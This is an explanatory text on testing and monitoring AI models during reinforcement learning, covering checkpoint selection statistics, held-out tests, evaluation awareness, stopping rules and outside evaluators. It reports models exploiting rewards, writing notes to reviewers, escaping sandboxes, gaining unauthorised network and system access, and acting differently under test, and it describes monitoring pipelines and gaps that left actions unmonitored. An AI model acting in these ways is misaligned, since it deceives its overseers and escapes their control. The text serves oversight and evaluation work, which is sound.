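When a person adjusts settings during training, such as the learning rate, the team can also replay the logged changes in new runs that nobody watches. If the new runs do as well as the original, the person has found a good schedule and needn't watch the next run. If they do worse, part of the benefit probably came from the person responding to what happened in the original run.

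### The best of twenty checkpoints

A training run leaves many checkpoints, and a team usually wants to keep the best. Suppose it tests 20 checkpoints on 50 episodes each, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%. Their scores still differ by chance. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears to succeed in

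50% + 1.87 × 7.1% ≈ 63%

of episodes. The extra 13 points are pure luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new episodes. If the team retests the winner on 200 fresh episodes, its expected score is 50%, and about 95% of such retests will give a score between 43% and 57%.

Real checkpoints do differ, so picking the top scorer can still help. Suppose their true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding the chance error of 7.1 points gives the scores a standard deviation of √(5² + 7.1²) ≈ 8.7 points, and the winner scores about 66% on average. But true differences account for only a third of the variance in scores (25 out of 75), so the winner's true rate averages about 55%. The team gains about 5 points by choosing it, although its score is about 16 points above the average.

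A small first test followed by a larger second one uses episodes efficiently. After testing all 20 checkpoints, the team could retest the best five on 200 new episodes each and choose the one that scores highest. If those five were equally good, the winner's score would still be about 4 points too high, because the team has again picked the highest of several scores. The team should therefore test only the final choice on a third set of episodes and report that score.

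### When a test becomes part of training

A team that looks at the same test every day may raise a reward weight because the score fell, drop a branch that scored badly, or stop the run at a peak. Each decision favours policies that do well on the test episodes, even if the agent never trains on them. A high score then reflects both skill and fit to the test, so it is no longer independent evidence of skill.

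Safety tests have the same weakness. Suppose a fault makes a checkpoint fail a test 90% of the time. The team makes a change that doesn't fix the fault, tests again, and repeats this until a version passes. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten faulty versions will pass. A pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, so the team should record how many attempts it made.

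A *held-out test* consists of tasks that the team doesn't use for training or for any decision about training. The team can run a separate development test as often as it likes and save the held-out test for a few points fixed in advance. People outside the training team can keep the tasks and report only whether the agent passed. If the team changes the agent because of a held-out result, that test has become a development test, and the team needs a new held-out test for the next decision.

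A held-out test still covers only what its makers thought to measure. Anthropic had its AI model Claude develop methods for correcting *alignment* failures, cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The researchers rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of capabilities they had chosen beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged other capabilities, and that it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

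Real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods and misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. The safer behaviour is better evidence of improvement than the higher test scores, because the team had worked to raise those scores.

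A monitor's findings can also serve as held-out evidence if they never enter the reward. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, so that training doesn't shape the text monitors read. Anthropic tries to follow the same rule, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that faulty settings caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought.

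### Properties that change within a run

Even a sound test result applies only to the checkpoint that produced it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that *evaluation awareness*, or recognising that a situation is a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A team that measured it only at the start would have considered it negligible.

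*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how awareness of being tested affects test scores, comparing how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

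The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that just mentioning an evaluation to the models made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. They caution that they could only approximately match test cases with real ones.

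If a model's guesses about a test's purpose change during a training run, its safety could appear to change too. Suppose a model guesses the purpose correctly in half of its attempts at one checkpoint and in 70% at a later one. With the success rates above, its score would rise from about 42% to 50%, even if its response to warnings in real use had not changed. A team that compares checkpoints needs to track what the model guesses the test is for and, where possible, check the scores against its behavior in real use.

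Training can also change how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models can increase that control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more capable models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A monitor that works on an early checkpoint therefore needs retesting later in the run.

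### A run that Anthropic rolled back

Anthropic reports that in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, it found a problem partway through the run and corrected it. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the notes now appeared in tasks that did not. The model also kept adding disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

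Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to exploit its rewards, and changed the training environments, which are the tasks and grading programs the model practises on. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also had this tendency, but Anthropic did not detect it until late in training.

A rollback works only if the earlier checkpoint lacks the problem. Finding no sign of it in a sample of transcripts can't rule out a rare behaviour, so the team has to keep checking after training resumes. The team should also check for other ways the agent seeks the grader's approval, because training in the changed environments could remove the notes to reviewers but leave a more general tendency to seek approval.

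Anthropic later tested how much harm such a tendency could do. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In tests where another language model simulated the results of every action, the trained model broke out of its restricted computer environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Because every training environment was known to be exploitable, the experiment is better evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct than of what a few exploitable environments would do in an ordinary run.

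### When developers stop a run

An agent can do harm during training, and a test before release comes too late to prevent it. The British government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the highest risk level, called Critical, even if the company has no plans to release it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically plan tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting.

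OpenAI has stopped training several times over such concerns. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also pointed to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale. Smaller runs give the team evidence about where a large run might lead before it starts, though they may not show behaviour that appears only in a more capable model.

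On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Later that month, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a run should continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the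 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants the senior managers in charge of a training run to be held accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes what happens if a model gets through anyway. These are OpenAI's main published triggers for stopping or blocking a run:

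| Trigger | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false | They pause the affected activity | In use from August 2026 |
| Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | The run pauses automatically | Guideline, September 2026 |
| The model recognises tests more often than a set limit allows | The limit blocks further progress | Guideline, September 2026 |
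| Any one of several senior managers rejects the safety case | The run does not go ahead | Guideline, September 2026 |
| Monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet | The work stops automatically | Described in November 2026 |

OpenAI says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If ruling out a false alarm took another 30 minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds could take about 720 more actions over the hour. An automatic stop avoids the time spent checking, but works only for events that a program can recognise reliably.

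A numerical limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a checkpoint passes if at most 10 of 100 transcripts show that the model recognised a test. A model that recognises 12% of tests will pass about a third of the time. A stricter rule would require the upper end of a 95% interval for the recognition rate to fall below the limit.

A developer can also withhold a model after training it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, so it may keep most of the earlier training and discard only the part that went wrong.

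### What people read and what programs read

People can read only a tiny part of the output from a large run. OpenAI uses classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to people. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

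Screening episodes in several stages leaves fewer for people to read. Suppose a run produces a million episodes a day and the first classifier flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 flagged episodes would take 167 hours to read, or a full working day for about 21 people. If automated investigators dismiss 98% of them, the remaining 20 take a little over three hours. Some of the 980 dismissed episodes may still be real problems.

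People can check training environments more thoroughly than episodes, because there are fewer of them. Anthropic's programs review every environment before and during a run, and people judge the ones that the programs flag. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to use only after repairs.

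Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning. It would also be useful to add known faults to the review queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

Recording everything helps only if a person or program reviews the record. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began to review its transcripts in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

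Anthropic's auditing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe either, according to the company's later assessment of the incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets. These tests should catch a repeat of the incidents, but as the company trains future models to pass them, it will need other tests for the problems they miss.

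### Outside evaluators inside the company

A developer chooses its own tests, sees the results first and has a commercial reason to continue training. Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest if they choose what to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

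OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal where it had done so.

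On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read training episodes and monitoring records.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers in secret, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
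- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

With access to checkpoints, METR could find out when a problem first appeared, which it couldn't do by testing only the finished model. METR also sets its own priorities within the agreed run, so its tests are closer to held-out tests than any the training team designs. Goodfire's work will probably be useful for fixing faults, but OpenAI will use the findings to change its models, so the work won't provide independent evidence that the changed models are safe.

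Apollo has somewhat better publication terms than the evaluators had in the summer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff, and the projects are short. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But he points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows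 its own safety rules, including its rules for stopping a run.
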